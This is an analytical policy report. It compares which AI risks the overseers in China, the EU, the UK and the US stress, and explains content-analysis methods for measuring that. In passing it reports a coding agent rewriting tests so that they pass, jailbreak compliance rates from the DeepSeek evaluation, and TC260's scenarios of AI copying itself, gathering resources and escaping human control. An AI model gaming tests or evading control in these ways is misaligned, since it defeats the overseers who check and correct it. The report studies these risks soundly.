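# Which AI risks national overseers prioritise: China, the EU, the UK and the US compared

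## The overseers, their parent bodies and the documents they publish

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to monitor advanced AI, meaning the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and the software agents that companies build on them. Some of these bodies test models, while others write technical standards or help enforce a law. This report uses *overseer* for any public body whose job is to assess advanced AI or set expectations for it, whether or not it has legal powers. China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States each have one, and Japan, South Korea, Singapore and France also have institutes. The report includes the EU among national overseers because its code of practice serves the same purpose for member states as national documents do elsewhere.

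Each overseer answers to an older and larger part of government, its *parent body*. These parent bodies have little in common. China's overseer works under the country's internet regulator, and the American one developed within an agency for measurement and standards. The overseers also write about different risks, and the two differences may be connected.

### Four bodies and their parents

China's overseer is a standards committee, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the country's most influential AI standards body. It formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, as Mark noted in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024), but in practice the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and online content,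 steers its AI work. TC260's main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose third version was released on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 organised the drafting under CAC guidance, and one of the CAC's technical centres was among the drafters. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, interprets this arrangement as deliberate. In its reading, the CAC was in no hurry to make further binding law after issuing its rules on generative AI, and the yearly framework maintains its influence in the meantime.

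The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal basis of the four. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG Connect), the Commission's technology department according to the law firm CMS's *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*. The office has more than 125 staff in six units, including one called "AI Safety", according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their developers and apply sanctions, while the office investigates and helps to prepare the decisions. The office's main document for this comparison is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which details the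 Act's requirements for developers. Part of the code covers *systemic risk*, the EU's legal term for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI has £66m a year and more than 100 technical staff. It publishes a research agenda and tests leading models before their public release (*pre-deployment evaluation*). It has no regulatory powers, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so its access to unreleased models depends on the companies' cooperation. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

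The American overseer has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a June 2025 note, NIST (2025) described its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its documents carry the name CAISI. It works through voluntary agreements with developers, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its focus as demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Commerce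 Secretary Howard Lutnick said of AI, "We're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The American overseer's parent body is now in question. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A month later, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). The centre's budget is also small. AP puts its allocation at $10m a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer counts about $15m for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year government loan.

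| Overseer | Parent body | Parent's main job | Overseer's legal powers | Main published document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 (China) | CAC in practice, Standardization Administration on paper | CAC: regulating the internet and online content | None of its own; the CAC can issue binding rules | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 |
| AI Office (EU) | DG Connect, European Commission | Digital and technology policy | Investigates and evaluates models under the AI Act; the Commission can impose sanctions | Code of practice for general-purpose AI |
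| AISI (UK) | DSIT | Science, innovation and technology policy | None | Research agenda |
| CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | NIST, in the Commerce Department; informally also the White House | Commerce: economic growth. NIST: measurement and standards | None | Test reports on particular models |

### Four classes of risk

The overseers sort risks differently. TC260 groups them by whether they arise in the technology itself, in its application, or indirectly, as effects on society and the environment. AISI groups them by research problem. A comparison requires categories independent of any overseer's own scheme, and four cover most of the risks.

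*Content control* means concern about model output that is illegal, politically unwelcome, false or propagandistic. A chatbot that repeats an invented story about a politician is an everyday example. *Misuse* means people using AI to do serious harm, as when someone who cannot program uses a model to write code that locks a company's files, then demands a ransom.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. In a minor, everyday case, a programmer tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests. Official documents more often use the term *loss of control*, which strictly means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. In September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", in remarks reported in PTI's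 *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He was referring to this kind of risk, though his phrase is loose enough to cover much else.

*Consumer harm* is harm to ordinary users or the people around them, such as deception, discrimination, loss of privacy, emotional dependence or unsafe advice. One example is a lonely teenager who cannot stop using a companion app.

Some risks fit none of the four categories. Geopolitechs lists job losses and the electricity consumption of data centres among the risks in TC260's first framework, and neither has much to do with a model's output or anyone's bad intentions. Others fit more than one. If a criminal clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother for money, the call is both misuse and consumer harm, and the cloned voice could also count as false content. The official headings are little help in sorting such cases.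 TC260's first framework put deepfake scams under application risks, the same heading that covered flaws in chips and help for people seeking nuclear or biochemical weapons knowledge. The measures a document calls for are a better guide. A limit on who can clone voices addresses misuse, while a warning label or a complaints channel addresses consumer harm.

Hijacked agents are also hard to classify. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, in simulations, agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sent phishing emails and ran malware after testers gave them malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task. Misuse is a better label for this than misalignment because, although the agent acts against its user's wishes, in a real attack someone would have intended that result.

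### The mission hypothesis

The *mission hypothesis* is that an overseer stresses the risks that its parent body already exists to deal with. It would do so because the parent body has staff who know one kind of problem, legal authority over that problem and a minister who takes the blame when it gets worse. For example, an internet regulator that already polices posts and videos can extend that work to chatbots with little extra effort, but it would need to hire specialists from outside its field to test whether a model can help to build a pathogen.

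Some American lawmakers already think an overseer's parent body matters. Transformer reported that members of the House Science Committee had considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's mission, to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", could conflict with safety work. This shows that people outside academia take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the parent body makes a difference.

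HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises a list of six AI risks published by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin. The first three, in order, are political security, cyberattacks and leaks of secrets, which closely match his ministry's work. The other three, foreign technology monopolies, strain on social governance and changes in warfare, fit it less well. Examples that seem to confirm the hypothesis, like this one, are easy to find and should not count for much. Ministers can be expected to write about risks within their own brief, and Chen's ministry is not the parent of TC260.

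A fair test has to define each parent body's mission before anyone reads the risk lists, because a broad mission can fit almost any result. The CAC's mission supports a clear prediction that content control should weigh more in TC260's documents than in the others. DG Connect's mission is too broad for a similar prediction. The decision that created the AI Office sets two objectives, promoting the uptake of AI and addressing its risks, and also has the office coordinate with enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. An emphasis on content, on consumers or almost entirely on market rules could each be claimed as support for the hypothesis.

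DSIT is harder to reconcile with the idea that a parent body's remit explains its overseer's priorities. Nothing in the brief of a science and technology ministry points particularly to cyberattacks or misaligned AI, yet AISI names both among its research areas. The institute is run by a man from GCHQ, which may explain the choice, but that would show the influence of the people hired rather than of the parent body. The evidence from Commerce is mixed even within one document. Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", much as one would expect of a commerce secretary, but the evaluation also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is content control and not an obvious task for a measurement and standards agency.

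Changes over time are better evidence than a snapshot. If an overseer's emphasis shifts while its parent stays the same, something other than the parent caused the shift. If the emphasis shifts after the overseer gets a new parent, that supports the hypothesis, but less than it might seem, because the politicians who moved the body may also have rewritten its agenda. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argued to AP that President Trump's appointments showed the administration framing model safety as a national security matter, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. On that view, the administration sets the priorities and the parent is incidental.

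A government's existing concerns can also determine which body it chooses to oversee AI. One that fears online speech above all may put its internet regulator in charge. The overseer's emphasis would then match its parent body's remit, even though the parent body did not cause that emphasis.

Political direction is one alternative to the hypothesis. Another is *policy diffusion*, the spread of ideas between governments through learning, competition, pressure or imitation. Overseers may also be reacting to what new models can do. The type of document is a fourth possible explanation.

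### Why the type of document matters

TC260's framework is meant to be comprehensive. Geopolitechs describes the first version as a "toolbox" and not hard law, so the drafters can add a risk by writing one more paragraph. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary on the third version, describes how the framework is carried into national standards, then industry rules, and then what companies do. A risk listed in the framework can be dropped along the way and never affect company practice.

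A code attached to a law is narrower in scope, because its drafters fill in duties that the law already contains and have no reason to cover what other parts of the law deal with. The AI Office also supports the AI Act's rules on prohibited practices and high-risk systems, which fall outside the general-purpose code. If the code contains little about biased hiring software, that does not mean the EU does not care about it.

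Research agendas list what people do not yet know. A harm that is well understood and that a regulator already handles is a low priority for research funding, however many people it hurts. An agenda is therefore a poor measure of how seriously a government takes the harms it omits.

A test report is narrower still. For its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Laboratory tests can measure this kind of compliance, but they can't easily measure emotional dependence on a chatbot, which builds up in people over months. The White House's AI Action Plan had also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so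 CAISI did not choose the subject freely.

Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and AP wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. AP's wording is too strong, because NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and NIST's list of AI publications includes new guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes that guidance as ten voluntary practices, written with two security agencies, for cases in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. Still, the centre may have tested for risks that are missing from its public reports and not published the results.

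The centre's incident guidance is almost entirely about misalignment. Its DeepSeek evaluation, published a year earlier, was largely about misuse, commercial performance and propaganda. A reader would infer different priorities from each document, though both have the Commerce Department on the title page as the parent body.

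## How to measure which risks a document stresses

Most pairs of documents are harder to tell apart than CAISI's incident guidance and its DeepSeek evaluation. Readers also tend to remember the passages they expected to find. Social scientists guard against this bias with *content analysis*, which uses fixed rules to turn text into counts that a second person can check by repeating them.

### From text to counts

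An analyst first chooses the documents, preferably by a rule set before reading them. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used national documents from the US and China, mostly from 2023 or later. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, so including it would probably have made them look more alike.

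The next choice is the unit to count. Sentences are easy to count, but one sentence may name cyberattacks, fraud and bias together. Splitting it into clauses allows each risk to be counted separately. Counting listed risks suits a framework that sets them out as headings, though a heading with one line under it then counts as much as one with two pages. In a test report, the natural unit is the test. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation would yield 19 units, one for each benchmark, regardless of how much text each takes up.

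The analyst then writes a codebook, which defines each category and gives examples of what belongs in it. The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a collection of AI laws and policies run from Georgetown University, has a codebook of 77 codes. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, shows that the codebook's entry for bias has a definition, a sample sentence (a ban on hiring tools that have had no bias audit in the past year) and keywords such as "fairness" and "unequal". Good codebooks also cover statements that almost fit a category. *Regulating AI* (2026), which coded reports by AI committees in US states, did not count "data privacy is important" as a risk but did count "there is a risk that individual data is leaked."

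Some researchers write the categories before reading the documents, and others develop them as they read. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) used the second method, adding codes as patterns appeared and then rereading every strategy against the finished list. Codes built this way fit the documents well, but they are a poor choice for testing the mission hypothesis, because an analyst who has already seen the risk lists can choose categories that produce a particular answer. The study's practice of storing the relevant text beside every coding decision is worth copying, because it lets sceptics check each one.

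Finally, two people code the same text without seeing each other's work. They then measure how often they agree, discuss the disagreements and add up the results.

### Four meanings of "priority"

Prioritising a risk can mean that a government's documents mention it, that they discuss it at length, that they impose a binding duty, or that the government commits money and staff to it. Governments often do some of these things without the others.

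*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) assessed both whether 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents mentioned a risk and how fully they covered it. A document gave a risk "good coverage" if it described specific measures against it, typically in at least a paragraph. Toxic content and AI systems pursuing their own goals each appeared in 38 documents, so a count of mentions would have ranked them equally. However, 45% of the documents on toxic content reached good coverage, compared with 26% of those on AI systems pursuing their own goals.

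| Risk | Documents mentioning it (of 684) | Good coverage among those |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 26% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 (19%) | 38% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 43% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 (12%) | 29% |
| Toxic content | 38 (6%) | 45% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 26% |
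| Interactions among many AI agents | 9 (1%) | 11% |

A document can discuss a risk in detail without requiring anyone to act on it, and a one-line ban backed by fines can do more than ten pages of voluntary advice. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored AI policies against a long list of risks and gave the top score of 3 only to provisions with enforcement behind them. Only 2% of the scores were 3s, nearly all of them for the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. According to the post, a 3 means only that a policy is meant to be enforceable, not that it is good or effective.

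Money and staff are the hardest to tie to a particular risk. AISI's total budget, for example, doesn't show how much goes to cyberattacks and how much to misalignment. Counting binding duties would give the UK and US overseers a score of zero for every risk, because they have no legal powers. That leaves the amount of text as the only measure that works for all four overseers, though writing about a risk takes little effort.

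### Shares, distance and agreement

The *emphasis share* of a class of risk is the fraction of a document's coded risk passages that concern it. If $n_k$ is the number of passages in class $k$, the share is

$$s_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}$$

To compare two documents, take the difference between their shares in each class, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the total:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |a_k - b_k|$$

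Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the two documents' shares in class $k$. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the documents have no class in common. It equals the fraction of one document's passages that would have to change class for its shares to match the other document's.

The following numbers are invented. Two documents, A and B, have 20 risk passages each.

| Class | A: passages | A: share | B: passages | B: share | Difference |
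|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content control | 12 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Misuse | 4 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Misalignment | 2 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Consumer harm | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The differences add up to 1.0, and the distance is half of that, 0.5. Half of A's passages would have to change class for A to have the same mix of classes as B.

Suppose that four of A's twelve content passages are about chatbots that explain how to make explosives. The first coder treated this as illegal output. A second coder treats it as help for an attacker and files all four under misuse, so her counts for A are 8, 8, 2 and 2. The two coders agree on 16 of the 20 passages, or 80%. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for it:

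$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.8. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, comes from multiplying the two coders' shares in each class and adding the products: $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.34$. Kappa is therefore $0.46 / 0.66$, or about 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The distance between A and B falls from 0.5 to 0.3 on the second coder's counts, even though many researchers would accept a kappa of 0.70. Four disputed passages are enough to cause this drop because they all shift the distance in the same direction. An acceptable kappa therefore doesn't guarantee a stable comparison. It also doesn't show that the codebook is right, because two coders who both follow a bad rule will agree perfectly.

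Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when a category is rare, as misalignment is in many official documents. Suppose two coders each mark 5 passages out of 100 as misalignment, but only 2 passages are marked by both. They agree on 94 of the 100, mostly because they agree on which passages are not about misalignment, but kappa is only about 0.37. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is about 0.93 for the same data. Kappa is the better guide here to whether the coders can recognise misalignment.

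### The MIT repository and the Georgetown archive

The best-known set of ready-made categories comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, set out to collect the many competing lists of AI risks and put them in one scheme. The current version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. One taxonomy sorts them by cause: whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it comes before or after deployment. The other sorts them by the kind of harm, into seven domains:

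- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domains divide into 24 subdomains. These fit the four classes of risk only roughly.

| Class | Closest MIT subdomains | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Content control | Toxic content; false or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | Political speech appears only as an example of toxic content |
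| Misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and scams; disinformation and surveillance at scale | Disinformation is also false content |
| Misalignment | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities | Dangerous capabilities also covers human attackers |
| Consumer harm | Discrimination; unequal performance across groups; loss of privacy; overreliance | Loss of privacy includes leaked trade secrets |

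The disinformation subdomain is especially hard to use in a comparison that includes China, because its definition covers both propaganda and "automated censorship". A rule requiring chatbots to block subversive speech and a warning about governments using AI to block speech could both be classified under it, although they reflect opposite concerns.

The documents come from AGORA, a collection of laws, standards and similar texts that "directly and substantively" address AI, built by researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Purdue University. It excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include guidance on applying that act to discriminatory algorithms. Annotators split long, wide-ranging bills, such as the annual US defence authorisation, into separate entries. One annotator reads each entry in full and codes only its operative text, ignoring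 preambles, and a second reviews the result.

To test reliability, Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of annotators code the same 21 documents. Gwet's AC1 averaged .83 across the 77 codes, which they call "generally substantial" agreement, but it ranged from .43 to 1. On the code with the lowest agreement, the two pairs must have disagreed on at least six of the 21 documents. The invented case above suggests that an AC1 of .83 is not equivalent to a kappa of .83.

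At least at its launch in 2024, most of AGORA's tags applied to whole documents, so they recorded whether a document mentioned a risk but not how much the document stressed it. Its risk codes also come from the AI Risk Management Framework published by NIST, the parent body of the American overseer. American documents will tend to use that framework's vocabulary, which makes AGORA slightly awkward to use as a neutral measure.

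### What the machine-coded mapping found

In October 2025, MIT and Georgetown researchers combined the two resources, classifying more than 950 AGORA documents by the MIT subdomains (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*). They used a language model because human coding on that scale is slow. According to CSET, the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. CSET's summary includes no score for how closely that model matched the reviewers.

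Six documents are a small test, and rare subdomains may hardly have appeared in them. Hung and colleagues note that all six came from US jurisdictions, so the pilot provides no evidence of how well the model codes a Chinese standard or an EU code.

The team updated the mapping in April 2026, with over 1,000 documents (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). The results of the two rounds broadly agree.

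| | October 2025 | Current results |
|---|---|---|
| Most covered | Governance failure; security weaknesses in AI systems; lack of transparency | Security weaknesses in AI systems; governance failure; lack of capability or robustness; loss of privacy; lack of transparency |
| Least covered | AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | The same three, then power centralisation and environmental harm |

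The collection had grown and the scoring method had changed, so the differences at the top of the ranking are not good evidence of a shift in policy. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a newsletter summary of the update by learnbydoingwithsteven, reports that the team moved from a five-point scale to a three-point one and rewrote the prompts to curb overconfident scores.

Privacy is the only one of the most covered subdomains that belongs to one of the four classes, so an analyst has to decide whether to count passages on the others. If document A in the invented example also had 20 passages on robustness and transparency, and B had none, adding a fifth class for "other" would raise the distance between them from 0.5 to 0.7. Leaving those passages out keeps the comparison on the four classes but hides that half of A is about something else.

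The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its collection as mostly English-language US documents, the majority of them federal and many only proposed. It warns against treating the results as representative of AI governance worldwide. It also found that the model tends to overstate which risks a document covers when the document contains governance-related language. The clearest case is "governance failure", the risk that oversight will not keep up with AI. A bill that sets up an oversight board contains many words about governance even if it never suggests that oversight might fail. An earlier version of the Initiative's *AI Governance Map* said that the model understood this category too poorly for its high rank to be used.

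Hung and colleagues' scoring rules forbid this error, since a description of governance structures no longer counts unless the document explains how those structures could fail. Governance failure was still the second most mentioned subdomain in their federal sample, appearing in 267 of 684 documents. Perhaps legislators do worry that much about failing oversight, but confirming this would take a human recount. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports in *The MIT AI Governance Map* that a systematic validation study is under way.

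The results for misuse need separate care. The appendix swaps the descriptions under the labels for fraud and for cyberattacks and weapons, so it is unclear which count belongs to which risk.

Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more attention when they match an established regulatory category, such as privacy or system security. This is close to the mission hypothesis. Their counts of mentions fit it, but their figures on detail fit less well. If experience with a risk led drafters to write about it at length, system security should score high on good coverage, but its score is only 22%, about half that of toxic content.

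### Studies that compare countries

Siddiqui and colleagues come closest to the comparison this report needs for China and the US. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read 44 documents in the original, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and coded 430 passages with an adapted version of AGORA's categories. They then judged how far the two countries agreed on each risk.

They found strong overlap on transparency to users and on reliability, and moderate overlap on robustness, bias, explainability, dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity. Privacy was the only major risk with weak overlap. They also found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, though this came up far more in American documents.

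The study didn't calculate a formal agreement statistic for its coding, though an editor checked samples and two authors rated each overlap independently before settling their differences. A bigger problem for this comparison is that companies produced 115 of the 241 Chinese passages (48%) but only 22 of the 189 American ones (12%), while 161 of the American passages came from the executive branch. Any difference in emphasis could therefore reflect a difference between companies and governments rather than between countries. The researchers also gathered their documents in April 2024, before TC260 published its first framework, and the American sample relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that his successor has since rescinded.

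*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined strategies from thirteen African states and the African Union. It rated how strongly each strategy presents AI as a driver of growth and how much space it gives to safety and risk. One group, which the paper calls "Development Champions", pays little attention to risk. The paper cautions that national strategies often set out aspirations that a government cannot carry out in the near term.

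Other researchers use topic modelling instead of a codebook. Software groups words that tend to occur together, and a person then names each group. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) applied this method to EU documents and reviewed similar earlier studies. One of these clustered 12 national strategies, and another found significant differences in priorities between China, the EU and the US. Topic modelling can handle large collections, but it only identifies patterns of words. It can show that two governments both write about "security", but not whether they mean stolen data, subversive posts or a runaway system.

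Language models given a codebook can do better, at least on easier material. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) had people sort 300 harms reported in the news into the seven MIT domains, then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same task. The model's F1 score, which falls when it applies a label wrongly or misses a case, averaged 0.90 across the domains. That is a good score, but seven broad domains are easier to tell apart than 24 subdomains, and a news story usually describes a harm more plainly than a statute does.

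### Comparing governments with these tools

The choice of documents can reverse a result. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* reports that alignment and control had the highest average of any category in the forum post's scores, at 1.04, while economic and systemic risks had the lowest, at 0.30. In Hung and colleagues' federal documents, AI pursuing its own goals was one of the less mentioned risks. The results most likely differ because the post covered prominent AI policies, apparently including AI companies' own commitments, while the federal sample includes every minor bill that touches on AI and weights it the same as a major executive order.

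AGORA's American bias therefore goes beyond missing countries. At its launch, 140 of its 168 fully coded documents were US federal laws or regulations, or parts of them. The rest came from American states and cities, the Chinese central government and the European Commission, and were too few for percentages to mean much. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Policy Navigator run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covers more than 80 countries. The Navigator would be a fairer place to start. The paper also describes a scheme that sorts policy documents by how abstract they are, with 15 layers in its latest form. Using documents from the same layer would at least avoid comparing a statement of principles with a test report.

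Translation can create or hide differences between documents. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so English writers have used both words in naming TC260's framework. Coding from a translation partly records the translator's choices, so analysts should work from the original wherever possible.

Even a fluent reader has to decide what kind of risk a passage is about. The explosives in the invented example have a real counterpart in a model evaluation by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the evaluation put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. President Biden's order treated chemical weapons as a question of how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do. An analyst who follows each document's own headings will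 find that China's documents stress content and America's stress misuse, while one who codes by the harm feared will find the two closer together. Both codings are defensible, so a comparison of the overseers' documents should report the distance under each. If China's emphasis on content appears only when coding by headings, the evidence for the mission hypothesis shows how the drafters classify risks, not which risks they worry about.

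## China: the AI Safety Governance Framework and the standard for generative AI services

TC260 writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a general catalogue of AI risks that companies can follow voluntarily. It also writes security requirements for generative AI services (services that produce text, images or other content), which include tests that companies use to show the CAC that a chatbot is fit for the public. The framework lists cyberattacks, weapons and AI that escapes human control, but the tests hardly cover these risks.

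### The 2024 framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) came out on 9 September, during China's annual cybersecurity week. According to Geopolitechs, TC260 led the drafting and collected views from across the AI field so that industry would accept the result. The framework recommends what developers, service providers and users "should" do, with no penalty for those who ignore it.

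The catalogue contains 26 risks, half of them "inherent" in the technology and half arising from its application.

| Heading | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent: models and algorithms | 6 | Bias; invented facts; theft of a model's parameters |
| Inherent: data | 4 | Collection without consent; illegal material in training data |
| Inherent: AI systems | 3 | Backdoors; foreign export restrictions that cut off chips |
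| Application: cyberspace | 5 | Output that threatens "ideological security"; automated cyberattacks |
| Application: real world | 3 | Help with drug crime or with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons |
| Application: cognition | 2 | Personalised feeds that narrow what people see; "cognitive warfare" |
| Application: ethics | 3 | Discrimination; upheaval in the social order; AI becoming uncontrollable |

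Geopolitechs lists indirect effects for this version, such as the electricity use of data centres. The 2024 text has no separate category for these effects and does not mention electricity. It refers to work only once, in a vague line about AI changing "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education".

The framework's headings are a poor guide to what TC260 feared, so the 26 risks are sorted here by the harm each one describes. Four concern content control: invented facts, illegal material in training data, output that threatens ideological security, and cognitive warfare. Seven are consumer harms, mostly discrimination, loss of privacy and deception. Three are misuse and one is misalignment. The other eleven, such as weak explainability and insecure computing infrastructure, fit none of these four classes. No second coder has checked this count, and some placements are open to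 dispute. Cognitive warfare, for example, could also count as misuse. But no reasonable sorting makes content control the main subject of the 2024 framework, which counts against the prediction that a committee working under the internet regulator will heavily stress content.

In the framework's only entry on misalignment, TC260 describes a risk that AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans". TC260's proposed response is much more modest. A table at the end of the framework matches each risk to countermeasures, and the one for uncontrollable AI is that systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, should have effective emergency controls. Elsewhere, TC260 tells users in those sectors to keep AI under human authorisation, but it does not ask developers to test whether a model can copy itself.

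Other entries have the same weakness. The countermeasure for criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks is to protect the model from interference while it runs, which does little for the people under attack. The countermeasures for weapons are more practical. Developers should keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training sets, and should be able to trace how customers use their systems. A count of listed risks gives all these entries equal weight, although TC260 planned a response to some and did little more than express concern about others.

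### What the 2025 version added

TC260 released the second version of the framework on 15 September 2025. China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, organised the drafting under CAC guidance, according to the official announcement translated by Geopolitechs. Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report that the acknowledgements list research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. Like the first version, the second was non-binding guidance.

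*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, identifies the new risk category and the grading of risks as the main changes. The category, "derivative" risks, covers the effects of widespread AI use on society and the environment, including job losses, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage on falling demand for "traditional labor", which is far more direct than the 2024 line about views on employment. The drafters also worried about people becoming emotionally dependent on AI, which the CAC has since addressed in rules on human-like AI services.

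The grading scheme assigns a system one of five levels, from low risk to extremely serious risk, based on how it will be used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. A capable agent that runs equipment across a power network would presumably score higher on all three factors than a translation tool in one office. The scheme is still general, and TC260 left the details to each sector's regulators. Ten days after the release, according to Sheehan and Singer, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

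Open-source models were a sensitive subject because Chinese companies release so many of them. Sheehan and Singer call the new version the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of models whose weights anyone can download. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The drafters feared that a flaw in one such model would spread to every product built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". The only countermeasure they proposed was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. It also doesn't address the criminals, because they won't submit their models for assessment.

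The new version explains the weapons risk in more detail than the earlier one. It acknowledges that ordinary training data can include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical arms, and that terrorists might obtain it through models that retrieve documents. Sheehan and Singer present the advice to exclude sensitive weapons data as one of the new version's countermeasures, but TC260 had already given that advice in 2024, in nearly the same words.

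The treatment of loss of control changed more. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, describes a sharper scenario in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, then gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. The drafters also added a general principle on trusted application and preventing loss of control. According to Sheehan and Singer, an appendix puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI, and the countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures are more specific than the emergency controls of 2024, but they still depend on someone noticing the problem in time and on the controls working.

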